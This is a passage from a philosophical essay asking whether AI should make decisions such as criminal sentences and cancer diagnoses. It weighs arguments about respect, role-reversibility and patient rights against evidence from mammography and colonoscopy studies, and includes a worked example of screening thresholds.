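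The contrast between Adam and Charles fits our first two cases fairly well. Reading a scan is mostly like diagnosing an engine, although Sparrow notes that balancing missed cancers against over-diagnosis is an ethical matter. Sentencing someone is more like Adam's choice, and a judge who simply adopted a program's answer would be shallow in the same way.

However, Adam's behaviour looks bad partly because he hardly thinks. If he had argued with the app for a week, found its reasons convincing and then decided, he would look much less foolish. Sparrow accepts that a machine may help as a book might, by showing someone a new way to frame the problem.

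The example is also about the person who has to decide, not someone in the burglar's position. It shows that a judge can't get rid of her responsibility by consulting an app, but we need Susienka's second premise to explain why the burglar would have a complaint. Sparrow concludes that a machine's designers or users do all the ethics involved in using it and are responsible for its actions. On that view, somebody is always responsible for the burglar's sentence, though it may be a designer who never knew he existed.

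### The bored judge and the hostile judge

The second premise counts against many human judges as well as against machines. A judge who has forty cases to hear before lunch and barely looks up from the file isn't bearing the moral weight of the decision. A judge who despises the defendant may be worse than a machine. So a human judge is able to give recognition, but having a human decide doesn't guarantee it.

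*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) makes a similar point against Purves and his colleagues. Real soldiers don't always act as ideal soldiers would. The article argues that if reasons for acting are what matters, we should prefer a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason to a soldier who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. A sentencing program can't despise anybody either, so a defendant who has met contempt in every court might reasonably prefer a program that feels nothing about him to the risk of another contemptuous judge.

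Defenders of human judges can reply that even a bored judge owes the defendant her attention. He can resent her for withholding it, and she can feel ashamed and do better with the next person. It makes little sense to resent a program for not caring. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that some of the human traits that cause great problems in decision-making also have great virtues. A judge's capacity for feeling, for example, can lead her to despise a defendant, but it also allows her to pity one.

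This gives some reason to prefer an imperfect human, but how strong a reason depends on how often the judges in a particular court actually recognise the people they sentence. Recognition may be valuable whether or not it makes sentences more accurate, but if a court gives each case four minutes, replacing its judges may lose very little recognition.

### Whether an institution can give recognition

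Perhaps the state can recognise a person without any individual official doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, laws and institutions can express respect, as a ban on torture does, or disrespect, as slavery did. A parliament could spend months debating what prison does to people, build its conclusions into a sentencing program with strict upper limits, and have the program explain each sentence to the offender. It would be odd to say that this system treats offenders with contempt.

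*Robots and respect*, an article on autonomous weapons, suggests that the answer depends on whose act we take the machine's decision to be. If the robot does the killing, something incapable of respect has killed a human being. If the robot is only the means by which its commanders kill, the objection has to rely on an account of respect that is "essentially conventional". Conventions can matter a great deal. Burning a worn-out flag, for example, shows respect in a way that throwing it in the bin doesn't, though both get rid of the flag. The article still argues that the case against the weapons is strong enough to justify a ban. But conventions change, and Huq suspects that our preference for dealing with a human will change with them.

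Susienka would say that the parliament has spread responsibility too thinly. She thinks that nobody bears responsibility for a decision when a whole community shares it and nobody feels it. The members thought hard about burglars in general but never considered this particular burglar.

That is a reasonable complaint, but Darwall's concept doesn't fully support it. Recognition respect for persons is impersonal, since any reason to give it to one person is a reason to give it to everyone. Susienka wants the judge to see a particular individual, perhaps at the worst moment of his life. This is closer to what the philosopher Robin Dillon calls *care respect*, which involves cherishing something as perhaps unique and responding to its fragility. We plausibly owe care respect to our friends, but Susienka needs a further argument to show that a court owes it to everyone it sentences.

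### Judging people by statistics

Susienka also objects that a program judges someone by what is true of people who resemble him. It may hold his postcode or his parents' actions against him, when he deserves a judgement about his own case. She goes too far when she adds that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. If nine in ten lumps that look a certain way are malignant, a patient with such a lump has a strong reason to get a biopsy.

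Huq has pointed out that human judges, like machines, generalise. A judge who keeps a man in custody because he has absconded twice before is relying on what she knows about people with similar records. If it is wrong to judge him as a member of a group, then she is wrong to do it too.

Solove and Matsumi share a narrower worry that algorithms rely too heavily on whatever can be expressed in numbers and ignore the rest. This is a fair criticism of a tool that turns a person into a risk score, but it applies less well to a language model that can read the whole file and a transcript of everything the defendant said in court. It is also an instrumental reason for having a human decide, because a program that leaves out relevant facts is likely to reach worse decisions. Once the program has all the facts, the remaining complaint is that nobody has considered them, which is already part of the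 second premise.

### Whether the judge has to be human

Suppose engineers one day build a machine that is a moral agent in every sense. It understands what prison is like, reflects on its own conduct and feels remorse when it gets a sentence wrong. It is not obvious why such a machine couldn't give a defendant recognition.

Philosophical accounts of respect give little support for ruling out a machine as the judge. Kant based the dignity of persons on their rational and autonomous wills, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sophisticated robots might qualify as persons on several accounts of personhood. A right to a human decision would then be a right to a decision by a moral agent, called human only because humans are the only moral agents we have.

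Susienka anticipates the objection. She grants that some AI systems are rudimentary agents, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she replies that they have no self-consciousness or emotions, and don't share the vulnerability from which compassion can grow. She also sees no reason to assume that more autonomous systems will become able to recognise anyone.

Others have tried to say what is missing. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave exactly as we do but have no experiences, and denies that algorithms are moral agents. In *Artificial Wisdom?*, the law professor Joshua Davis (2019) assumes that a future AI will surpass us on every question of fact. He suggests that it still couldn't judge if moral judgement needs a first-person point of view and a machine can't have one, though he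 offers this only as the beginnings of an argument.

A less demanding standard concerns only what a machine can do. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot will sometimes make mistakes, so it needs to be able to interpret human expressions of blame and respond properly to them. A robot might do that without feeling anything, and presumably so could Véliz's zombies. Anyone who thinks that bearing moral weight involves feeling it will therefore find this standard too weak.

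Sparrow is the most sceptical. He struggles to imagine a machine whose life could be blighted by guilt, and thinks we could attribute remorse to one only if it had an expressive face and body and shared our daily lives. He suspects it would then be unclear whether it was a machine. This somewhat helps the other side, because it suggests that anything that passed his test would have a good claim to be treated as one of us.

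So Susienka's first reply gives good grounds for excluding present systems, but it would fail if machines acquired what they now lack. Her second reply is meant to hold even then. She says that a machine that could bear the moral weight would still lack the obligations human beings have to one another, and that we might be wrong to pass our responsibilities to it.

This is hard to reconcile with her account of where a judge's obligations come from. A newly appointed judge has never met the burglar, but on Susienka's account she owes him justice because of her role. If a machine were a full moral agent and the state made it a judge, it should acquire the same duties in the same way. Susienka could answer that a judge must also be someone who can fall ill, go to prison and die. But then the objection is about the machine's relation to the defendant, perhaps that it could never be judged as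 he is, and no longer about whether it can respect him.

This objection is weaker against her argument about the people who hand over decisions. Citizens who left every hard case to wise artificial judges could lose their sense of responsibility, just as they might if they relied on an unfeeling program. If a machine can truly recognise the burglar, he may have no good reason to insist on a human judge, but his fellow citizens might still have a good reason to do so.

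## Cancer diagnosis: finding a fact, and what surrounds it

A patient waiting for the result of a scan mainly wants to know whether she has cancer. The radiologist who reads it has usually never met her and has hundreds of other scans to read that week, so the patient can't expect much recognition from him. This makes it easier than in sentencing to believe that nothing of value depends on a human deciding. Schneier's point about tumours provides the first premise of a short argument for that belief:

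1. Whether a patient has a malignant tumour is a question of fact, so the correct answer is the same whoever gives it.
2. The point of answering a question of fact is to get the correct answer.
3. So if a program is at least as accurate as a doctor, the patient loses nothing of inherent significance when the program answers.

The first premise needs a small qualification. Screening often finds ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts of the breast. Some of these growths would never have become dangerous, and doctors can reasonably disagree about whether to call them cancer. But the profession decides how to classify them in general, so the radiologist reading a particular scan only has to say what is there.

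The second premise is false as it stands. Whether a man broke into a house is also a question of fact, yet many people who would let a program read their scans would not let one find them guilty. A guilty verdict differs from a diagnosis because it also condemns the person it is about. The argument therefore works for cancer because the question is factual and because the answer only informs the patient.

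A diagnosis also leads to decisions that are not purely factual. DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, counts a patient's diagnosis among the facts of her situation, but argues that no high-stakes decision is only about facts. He doubts that AI could ever combine the facts with what we owe to people. Even if he is right, a program could supply the facts and leave the rest to someone else. So it helps to consider four tasks separately: reading the image, choosing a threshold for calling people back, talking with the patient and choosing a treatment.

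### Reading the image

The best evidence about AI in cancer screening comes from mammography, where two radiologists normally read each set of breast X-rays. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, a program sorted the scans for reading by one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas. It replaced the second reader for many women, but a radiologist still read every scan.

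ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in early results, radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do and detection rose by 29 per cent. But finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some of the extra ones may be harmless. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

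In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12 per cent reduction, which is too generous because the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 per cent worse, and they succeeded.

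They also compared *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening catches, and *specificity*, the share of healthy women it correctly clears. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

The German PRAIM study was larger but less rigorous. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 462,000 women at 12 screening sites. The program supported the radiologists in two ways:

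- It tagged scans that it scored as very unlikely to show cancer as "normal" before anyone read them.
- If a radiologist passed a scan that it scored as highly suspicious, it showed a warning and asked the radiologist to look again.

Radiologists always made the final decision about whom to call back. With AI they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and they called back slightly fewer women.

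This study is weaker evidence than MASAI, however, partly because nobody assigned the women at random. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the program, and some used it for the scans tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group, so the researchers had to correct for it. Before the correction the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so over half of the reported gain depends on the correction. The correction seems reasonable and held up in several tests, but some of the researchers work for the company that makes the program.

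PRAIM is more useful for showing how the program and radiologists divided the work. The program's warnings led radiologists to call back 541 women whom they would otherwise have sent home, and 204 of those women had cancer. Radiologists also called back 1,905 women whose scans the program had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Those 20 women have good reason to be glad that a human looked, but the other 1,885 had to come back for further tests that found no cancer, or about 94 women for every cancer found.

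Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Radiologists would have read 57 per cent fewer scans. Screening would still have found 16.7 per cent more cancers than ordinary double reading and called back 15 per cent fewer women. These figures describe a hypothetical programme, and neither study tested software working alone. Still, the estimate suggests that for more than half of all scans, the results give little reason to keep a human reader.

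That leaves inherent significance, which is hard to find in this step. Nobody speaks to the patient, weighs her interests or holds her to account while reading her scan.

### Setting the threshold

Programs of this kind score scans rather than simply reporting that a woman has cancer. The scores in PRAIM run from 0 to 1, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before anyone acts on it. An invented example shows what depends on that choice.

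A screening programme examines 10,000 people, of whom 60 have cancer. Its radiologists find 48 of the cancers and call back 300 healthy people. A machine working alone would find 54 and call back 420 healthy people. Keeping the radiologists means missing six more cancers but avoiding 120 false alarms.

Whether the machine or the radiologists give better results depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. Suppose one missed cancer is as bad as *k* false alarms. The machine gives better results if 6*k* is greater than 120, which means *k* must be greater than 20. Someone who thinks *k* is only 10 should keep the radiologists because their results are better, and doesn't need to claim that having a human reader matters in itself.

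Suppose that *k* is 50. The machine's advantage is then worth 6 × 50 − 120 = 180 false alarms. On the weight model, where better results can outweigh the loss of a human, the programme should keep its radiologists only if having a human reader is worth at least 180 ÷ 10,000 = 0.018 of a false alarm to each person. Each person would have to be willing to raise their risk of a needless recall by at least 1.8 percentage points to have a human read the scan.

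People give up more than that for things they care about, so the arithmetic alone doesn't rule out keeping the radiologists. But it is hard to say what they would gain, given that they will never meet the radiologist or learn anything about him. The loss also falls on just six people, who go home with a cancer that the machine would have found. Some of them will discover it later and still recover, and a few may have tumours that would never have harmed them, but the others could die because of a preference they may not have shared.

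The machine's extra false alarms are also partly a matter of choice. The hospital can change them by moving the cut-off:

| Machine calls back everyone scoring above | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Extra false alarms for each extra cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48 | 12 | 180 | – |
| 0.8 | 52 | 8 | 300 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 54 | 6 | 420 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 3 | 1,020 | 200 |

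At a cut-off of 0.9, the machine finds as many cancers as the radiologists and raises 120 fewer false alarms. At 0.8, it raises as many false alarms as they do and finds four more cancers. If *k* is 50, 0.8 is the best of these settings, because lowering the cut-off to 0.7 adds 60 false alarms for each extra cancer. If *k* is 100, the hospital should choose 0.7.

Better knowledge of tumours would make the numbers in the table more accurate, but the hospital would still have to choose a row. The choice depends on how much fear, how many biopsies and how much unnecessary treatment we should accept to find one more cancer. Two people can agree on every number and still disagree about this without either being wrong about the facts.

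*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar pattern in a real test of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The system caught 54.1 per cent of cancers, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader, but it cleared 94.3 per cent of healthy women, compared with the reader's 95.2 per cent. That would mean about 90 more false alarms per 10,000 healthy women, before a second reader or anyone else checked them. When the researchers installed the system at 12 sites, the new scans differed from the old ones and they had to adjust the threshold for flagging a scan. A hospital that didn't adjust it could end up with a different balance between missed cancers and false alarms that nobody chose.

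It does seem to matter that people settle this balance, because they are deciding whose interests to put at risk, and by how much. A machine could recommend a cut-off, but the public could reasonably expect a person or a committee to adopt it and defend it. But this gives no individual patient a right to a human reader, because the committee chooses once for everybody, like the bank that sets a cut-off for loans.

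Handing the scans to a machine may bring this judgement under better control. Radiologists have thresholds too, but they differ from one another and mostly can't say where theirs lie. A health service can publish a cut-off of 0.8 and patients' groups can dispute it, though in practice the reasons behind it may be less clear. Eisemann and colleagues explain that PRAIM's thresholds were set to tag about 60 per cent of scans as normal and to trigger warnings on 1.5 per cent. Those are targets for how often the program should act, and anyone who wants to know how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found has to work it out from the results.

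A hospital could in principle also let each patient choose her own cut-off. Someone whose sister died of breast cancer might want the lowest one, while someone who found her last biopsy terrifying might prefer a higher one. A machine could apply each woman's choice exactly, which a radiologist could hardly do.

### Telling the patient and choosing treatment

Most people who attend screening have nothing wrong with them, and a letter is a good way to tell them so. But someone who has cancer may need to ask the same question three times, or to sit in silence for a while with somebody who understands what she has just heard. If a machine gave her the same facts in the same gentle tone, she could still reasonably mind that nobody had thought it worth being there. This conversation is probably the best place in the cancer case to look for inherent significance.

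The person who tells her doesn't have to be the one who made the diagnosis. A doctor often explains what a radiologist or pathologist has found, and patients don't usually mind. She needs someone who knows enough to answer her questions and has time to do it. If AI reduces radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, hospitals could spend some of the money saved on these conversations, though they could also just keep it.

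Choosing treatment involves values even more clearly. A woman with DCIS may have to choose between an operation that could turn out to be unnecessary and years of check-ups that could catch a dangerous change too late. Which option is better for her depends partly on how much she minds surgery, uncertainty or a slightly higher risk of death. Anyone who designed a program to rank the options by expected years of life would already have decided how much these things should count, and so would a surgeon who simply told her to have the operation.

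In this case the human who should decide is the patient. A program that chose for her would take away her authority over her own body, but so would a doctor, so replacing the program with a doctor wouldn't resolve her complaint. She might still want a doctor's help in working out what she cares about, and an adviser who has sat with many frightened patients may offer something that a list of probabilities lacks.

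Allocating scarce treatments is harder because no patient can decide for herself. DeVita discusses how to choose who receives a donated kidney. People legitimately disagree about whether general health should count for more than age or time on the waiting list. Whoever chooses has to tell some patients that others will go first, and those patients can demand a justification. Patients waiting for scan results don't compete in this way, because giving one patient an accurate result doesn't deprive another of one.

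### Whether the duty of care covers the diagnosis

A defender of human diagnosis could reply that this divides medicine too neatly. Susienka holds that a doctor who leaves an important decision to a program fails in her duty of care, and diagnosing a patient seems to be part of caring for them. On this view, a doctor who relays a program's diagnosis fails to provide part of the care she owes the patient, even if the diagnosis is right.

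The reply confuses two kinds of duty. Some duties require a particular person to do something herself. If I promise to listen to you, I can't send someone else. Other duties require only that she make sure something is done well. A doctor who needs a blood count sends the sample to a laboratory, where a machine counts the cells, and nobody thinks she has neglected her patient. Diagnosis from an image seems to be a duty of the second kind. If the machine is more accurate, her duty of care is a reason to use it.

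A better version of the objection is that a doctor should be able to tell her patient why she believes the patient has cancer, and she can't do this if the belief comes from a program whose workings nobody understands. An explanation may help patients accept a diagnosis and persist with an unpleasant treatment. By giving one, the doctor also treats patients as people who are entitled to understand what is happening to them, which seems valuable even when the explanation changes nothing.

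The objection has less force in cancer care than it might elsewhere. A suspicious mammogram leads to further tests, and a biopsy normally establishes the diagnosis. The doctor can then explain what the cells looked like under the microscope, whatever first drew attention to them. Human readers can't always explain much either, and "it looked suspicious to me" tells a patient very little. Doctors also prescribe some drugs, such as lithium, without fully knowing why they work. They can still explain the evidence for a drug and how reliable it has been, and they can do the same for a well-tested program.

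The objection is more serious when a diagnosis comes from a conversation. A GP who suspects that a patient's stomach pains are caused by grief has to listen to him to find out, and he came partly to be heard. Replacing her would remove some of the care along with the diagnosis. A radiologist reading a mammogram in another building doesn't listen to the patient in this way.

### What happens to doctors' skill

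Doctors may also get worse at diagnosing if they stop, which is an instrumental reason to keep them doing it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out such growths. Zhou (2025) summarises their findings in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, but in only 22.4 per cent when they worked without it in the three months afterwards.

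A fall of six percentage points in three months is alarming if AI caused it, but the study can't show that it did. The researchers compared patients from two periods without assigning them at random, and the two groups differed somewhat in sex and in how many had sedation. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way.

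A newer study, however, found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors found more while they had AI, but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards.

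This trial had a preplanned comparison and more than three times as many procedures, so it deserves more weight, but it included too few doctors to rule out a modest loss of skill. Deskilling is a reasonable worry, supported so far by one suggestive study.

Even if the worry about doctors losing their skills is correct, it doesn't show that a doctor should decide every case. Doctors need their skills in case the AI fails or encounters something new, and to tell when it is going wrong. A hospital could maintain those skills by testing its doctors regularly on old cases, or by having them do one in ten procedures unaided. The patients in the other nine would have no grounds for complaint. If AI became so reliable that nobody ever needed the old skill, losing it would be no worse for patients than losing the ability to diagnose diabetes by tasting urine.

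### The right to refuse

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who work on medical ethics, have defended a patient's right to refuse AI diagnosis and be diagnosed by a doctor instead. The doctor could still use equipment with AI in it, but would have to make the diagnosis personally. Ploug and Holm gave three kinds of reason: the doctor's part in helping patients form and act on their own values, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and the effects that medical AI may have on society.

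Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, say that this right is best justified as protecting the citizen as a political actor. Someone who fears what AI will do to society can act on that fear by refusing to take part, provided her concerns are rational and satisfy "public reason" (roughly, that they rest on grounds other citizens could accept).

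This is an unusual basis for a medical right, because it makes refusing an AI diagnosis more like a boycott than like asking for a better doctor. The proviso is also awkward, because a hospital that applied it would have to examine its patients' politics. A simpler basis is that competent adults may refuse medical procedures for their own reasons. A patient can refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and her doctors can respect this without thinking that anything is wrong with the blood. A right to refuse AI diagnosis would likewise show only that some patients want human diagnosis and that their wishes count, not that human diagnosis has inherent significance.

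Ploug and Holm themselves see limits to what refusal can achieve. A patient who refuses avoids the machine's mistakes but can't correct them, and she loses whatever benefits it offers. As those benefits grow, she will be under more pressure to give up the right to refuse. Ploug and Holm therefore propose a right to a second opinion as well, which they think another, independent AI system could provide. This is hard to reconcile with the view that every patient is owed a human diagnosis. The proposal is meant to let patients protect themselves against error, and a second machine may do that well enough.

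According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, patients in Britain can legally refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but it is less clear that they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their samples. The law goes further on disclosure. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* notes that EU law has required since August 2026 that patients be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and that Italy requires disclosure whenever AI contributes to their care. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* reports that Ploug and several colleagues also want patients to have rights to an explanation and to give or withdraw consent.

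A right to refuse the machine's reading would do little harm at first. If 500 of the 10,000 people in the invented programme insisted on a radiologist, about three of them would have cancer. The radiologists find 80 per cent of cancers and the machine finds 90 per cent at the 0.7 cut-off, so the refusals would lead on average to one extra missed cancer every three or four rounds of screening, and only among people who had chosen to take that risk.

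In the longer term, letting patients choose a human reader means paying to maintain a second system. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out that a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a reasonable alternative. If machines read nearly every scan, the few remaining radiologists would get little practice, and the patients who chose them would be relying on people whose skills were declining. Keeping those radiologists good enough might mean giving them scans from people who never asked for a human reader. At some point, a health service could reasonably decide that the money would be better spent elsewhere, as long as patients could still refuse to be screened.

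### What patients want

Experiments have found that patients are wary of medical AI. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge reported that people were less willing to use a medical service when a computer provided it, even when told that it performed as well as a doctor. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that people see themselves as unique and expect a machine to treat them like everybody else. The resistance faded when the researchers described the care as personalised, or when the computer only supported a doctor who made the decision.

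These experiments come close to an equal-outcome comparison, but they don't establish that people value a human for his own sake. Someone who believes that a machine will overlook what is unusual about her doesn't believe that it will be as accurate *for her*, whatever its average record, so her objection is about results. That would explain why a promise of personalised care reduced such objections.

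*Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, a later survey, found a similar preference for human control. Patients gave AI diagnosis an average comfort rating of 3.90 if a doctor supervised it and 1.64 if nobody did. When asked whom to follow if the doctor and the AI disagreed about a diagnosis, 66.8 per cent chose the doctor, 2.6 per cent chose the AI, and about a quarter were undecided. These patients may simply have thought the doctor was more likely to be right, which was a sensible assumption for much of medicine at the time. Today's patients have better reasons to doubt it and could answer differently.

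Interviews give a better idea of the reasons for the numbers. Participants in the focus groups described in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to opt out of AI, dispute its recommendations and correct its mistakes. Someone who wants to correct a machine's mistakes is mostly worried about the mistakes. Patients could still want a choice however accurate AI became, but that is a wish for control over their own care, and they could use that control to choose the machine.

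Many of the people interviewed about stroke care for *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence* also wanted patients to have a say. One patient disagreed. He thought doctors must be free to choose their own methods, since nobody asks patients whether a doctor may use a computer or which books he may read. That seems right about how a doctor gets a scan read, but it would be a poor reason to leave the patient out of the discussion about whether to have the operation.

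## Equality between judge and judged

A judge can stand trial like anybody else. When she sends a burglar to prison, she exercises power over him, and he may accept that power more readily from someone who lives under the same law than from a sentencing program, which isn't subject to any law. This equality seems less important in cancer diagnosis, because the fact that a radiologist can get cancer too gives her patients no reason to prefer her to a program.

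### Reciprocity and the rule of law

Tasioulas argues that a machine judge falls short even of the rule of law, the standard it seems best placed to meet. He defines the rule of law as a set of formal requirements taken from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, stable and possible to obey, and officials must act in line with them. Tasioulas leaves democracy and mercy out of the definition, partly to give machines their best chance of meeting it. A program that never gets tired or takes a bribe could well apply the law more faithfully than many judges.

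He then asks what these requirements are for. His answer is *rational autonomy*, the capacity to step back from one's desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on the conclusion. People who know the law can take it into account in their decisions, but only if officials later apply the law that they announced. The rest of his argument has four steps:

1. A citizen exercises rational autonomy when she guides her conduct by the law.
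2. A judge exercises the same capacity when he commits himself to the law and decides her case as he does because the law requires it.
3. Each can then recognise the other as a rational agent who answers to the same standards. Tasioulas calls this *reciprocity*, and thinks it valuable in itself.
4. A program can't commit itself to anything, so it can't take part in this relationship, however accurately it applies the law.

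Tasioulas illustrates the relationship with a passage from Plato's *Laws*, in which the doctors who treat slaves prescribe by trial and error and explain nothing, while those who treat free citizens question the patient, teach him about his illness and prescribe nothing until he agrees. Tasioulas thinks a trial resembles the free citizen's consultation, because the parties argue their case and the judge shows in her reasons that she has considered what they said.

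If a program replaces the judge, the citizen's side of the relationship remains, because she can still learn the law, work out what the program will do and plan accordingly. The other side still includes rational agents, the legislators who made the law, although none of them has dealt with her case. So the loss is real on Tasioulas's account, but smaller than the contrast between a judge and a machine first suggests.

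Tasioulas accepts that reciprocity may be worth little or nothing where courts regularly misapply the law or the law is grossly unjust. He also expects critics to say that he has compared machines with ideal judges. He answers that human courts at least make reciprocity possible, and so give people something to hope for. That hope has value, but it is little consolation to a defendant whose judge didn't listen.

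### Role-reversibility

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, want a defence of human judgement that will survive better machines. They expect the usual defence, that people catch errors which machines miss, to wear thin. Theirs starts from democracy:

1. In a democracy, citizens govern themselves as equals.
2. So whoever judges a citizen must be exposed, in turn, to the same kind of judgement and its effects.
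3. A machine has no such exposure.
4. So a machine judge breaks the equality between judge and judged, however accurate its decisions are.

They call the condition in step 2 *role-reversibility*: whoever judges could in turn face judgement under the same rules.

Most of the argument depends on that step. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson explain it by imagining what each party should be able to say, in a passage that the law professor Frank Pasquale quotes in his 2019 review for Jotwell. The judge should be able to say that she is applying limits we have placed on ourselves, and that somebody else happens to be subject to them this time. The defendant should be able to say that we do the judging ourselves, and that somebody else happens to be doing it this time. The "we" in both statements includes both people. Neither could say this if citizens took their verdicts from an oracle, even one that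 was always right.

Pasquale also reports a more practical reason, which is that decision-makers who are exposed to judgement will take it seriously and see how grave it is for the people affected. This claim about how judges behave looks instrumental, at least if taking a case seriously leads to better decisions. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that role-reversibility has intrinsic value even if it makes decisions no more accurate, and only that claim is relevant to the equal-outcome comparison.

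Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror comes from the general public, hears a case and goes home, and next year she could be the defendant. She responds to judging as a human being, not as an official. They think a jury makes the legal system acknowledge the human cost of judgement and turns the trial into a democratic act, even when it reaches the same verdict a judge would have. They consider this one of the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim it is why juries came about. Tasioulas likewise sees the jury as a way of extending reciprocity to citizens without legal training.

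The jury example supports human verdicts better than human sentencing, because in most American cases a judge chooses the sentence. It is much harder to imagine the burglar changing places with a career judge, an official who may send people to prison for thirty years. If the jury is the model of equality between judge and judged, a career judge already doesn't fully meet it. The argument may then favour replacing her with a panel of citizens as much as it favours keeping her instead of a machine.

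Henderson (2019), in *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend*, applies the idea to lawyers. He thinks a machine could in principle do all of a defence lawyer's work. He treats prosecutors differently because they can decide not to bring a case, and hardly anyone can review that decision. Yet he allows that the benefits of automating prosecution might outweigh the loss of role-reversibility, so long as the judge or jury who makes the final decision is human, "or at least" role-reversible. So he seems willing to weigh role-reversibility against other goods for prosecutors but not for judges or juries.

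### Robot defendants

Henderson's "or at least" matters because role-reversibility doesn't strictly require a human. In an aside for science fiction readers, he and Brennan-Marquez add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors when it has robot defendants. Susienka's argument left open what a machine would lack if it were a moral agent in every sense. On Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's view, it would lack exposure to the law until courts could put it on trial.

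A legislature could meet that condition in name only, by passing a law under which courts try sentencing programs for their errors and delete the guilty ones. As far as anyone knows, present programs have nothing to lose by deletion, so they would still have no real stake in the law. Pasquale similarly says that a robot might look remorseful on its way to jail but would only be simulating the emotion. A robot defendant would therefore have a real stake in the law only if punishment could hurt it.

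Even that might not be enough. Suppose that robots came to dread deletion but didn't mind confinement. A robot judge could then face a penalty it feared, but nothing like the three years in prison it gave the burglar. Role-reversibility seems to require that the judge's exposure to punishment roughly match the defendant's, which human bodies and lifespans currently ensure.

### Afrouzi's objection

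Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that role-reversibility is an ideal of democratic government, but calls it a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends. Machine judges might achieve those ends in another way, so role-reversibility could be necessary only while humans do the judging. He concludes more generally that a new technology can separate a formal ideal from the ends it normally accompanies, so we should examine the two independently.

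Under a familiar rule for sharing cake, one child cuts and the other chooses, so the cutter has to live with the result and has good reason to be fair. The rule would serve no purpose if a machine did the cutting, because a machine has no appetite. Exposure to the law may likewise discourage judges from treating others with a severity they would never accept for themselves. A program has no interests of its own to protect, but its designers do, and they should certainly live under the law it applies.

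The strength of the objection depends on what we want role-reversibility to achieve. If we want judges to be careful and impartial, a machine might manage that without being subject to judgment itself. Role-reversibility is harder to replace if the aim is for citizens to judge one another as equals. If housemates who take turns cooking hired a caterer, they could eat equally good dinners but would no longer be taking turns. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can say that self-government is partly like this. Afrouzi could answer that citizens govern themselves well enough by controlling the rules, whoever or whatever applies them.

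The disagreement is therefore about whether equality requires a human judge. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi opposes machine judges because of how they reach their decisions.

### Judges who are not exposed

An ordinary judge lives under the law she applies, belongs to the community that made it, and would suffer in prison much as the burglar does. These features can come apart:

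| Who decides | Could stand trial under the same law? | Belongs to the political community? | Would suffer in prison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge who will never be poor or prosecuted | In theory | Yes | Yes |
| A foreign judge | While she is in the country | No | Yes |
| A judge with lifelong immunity | No | Yes | Yes |
| A sentencing program | No | No | No |
| A legislature that adopts a program binding on its members | Its members could | Its members do | Its members would |

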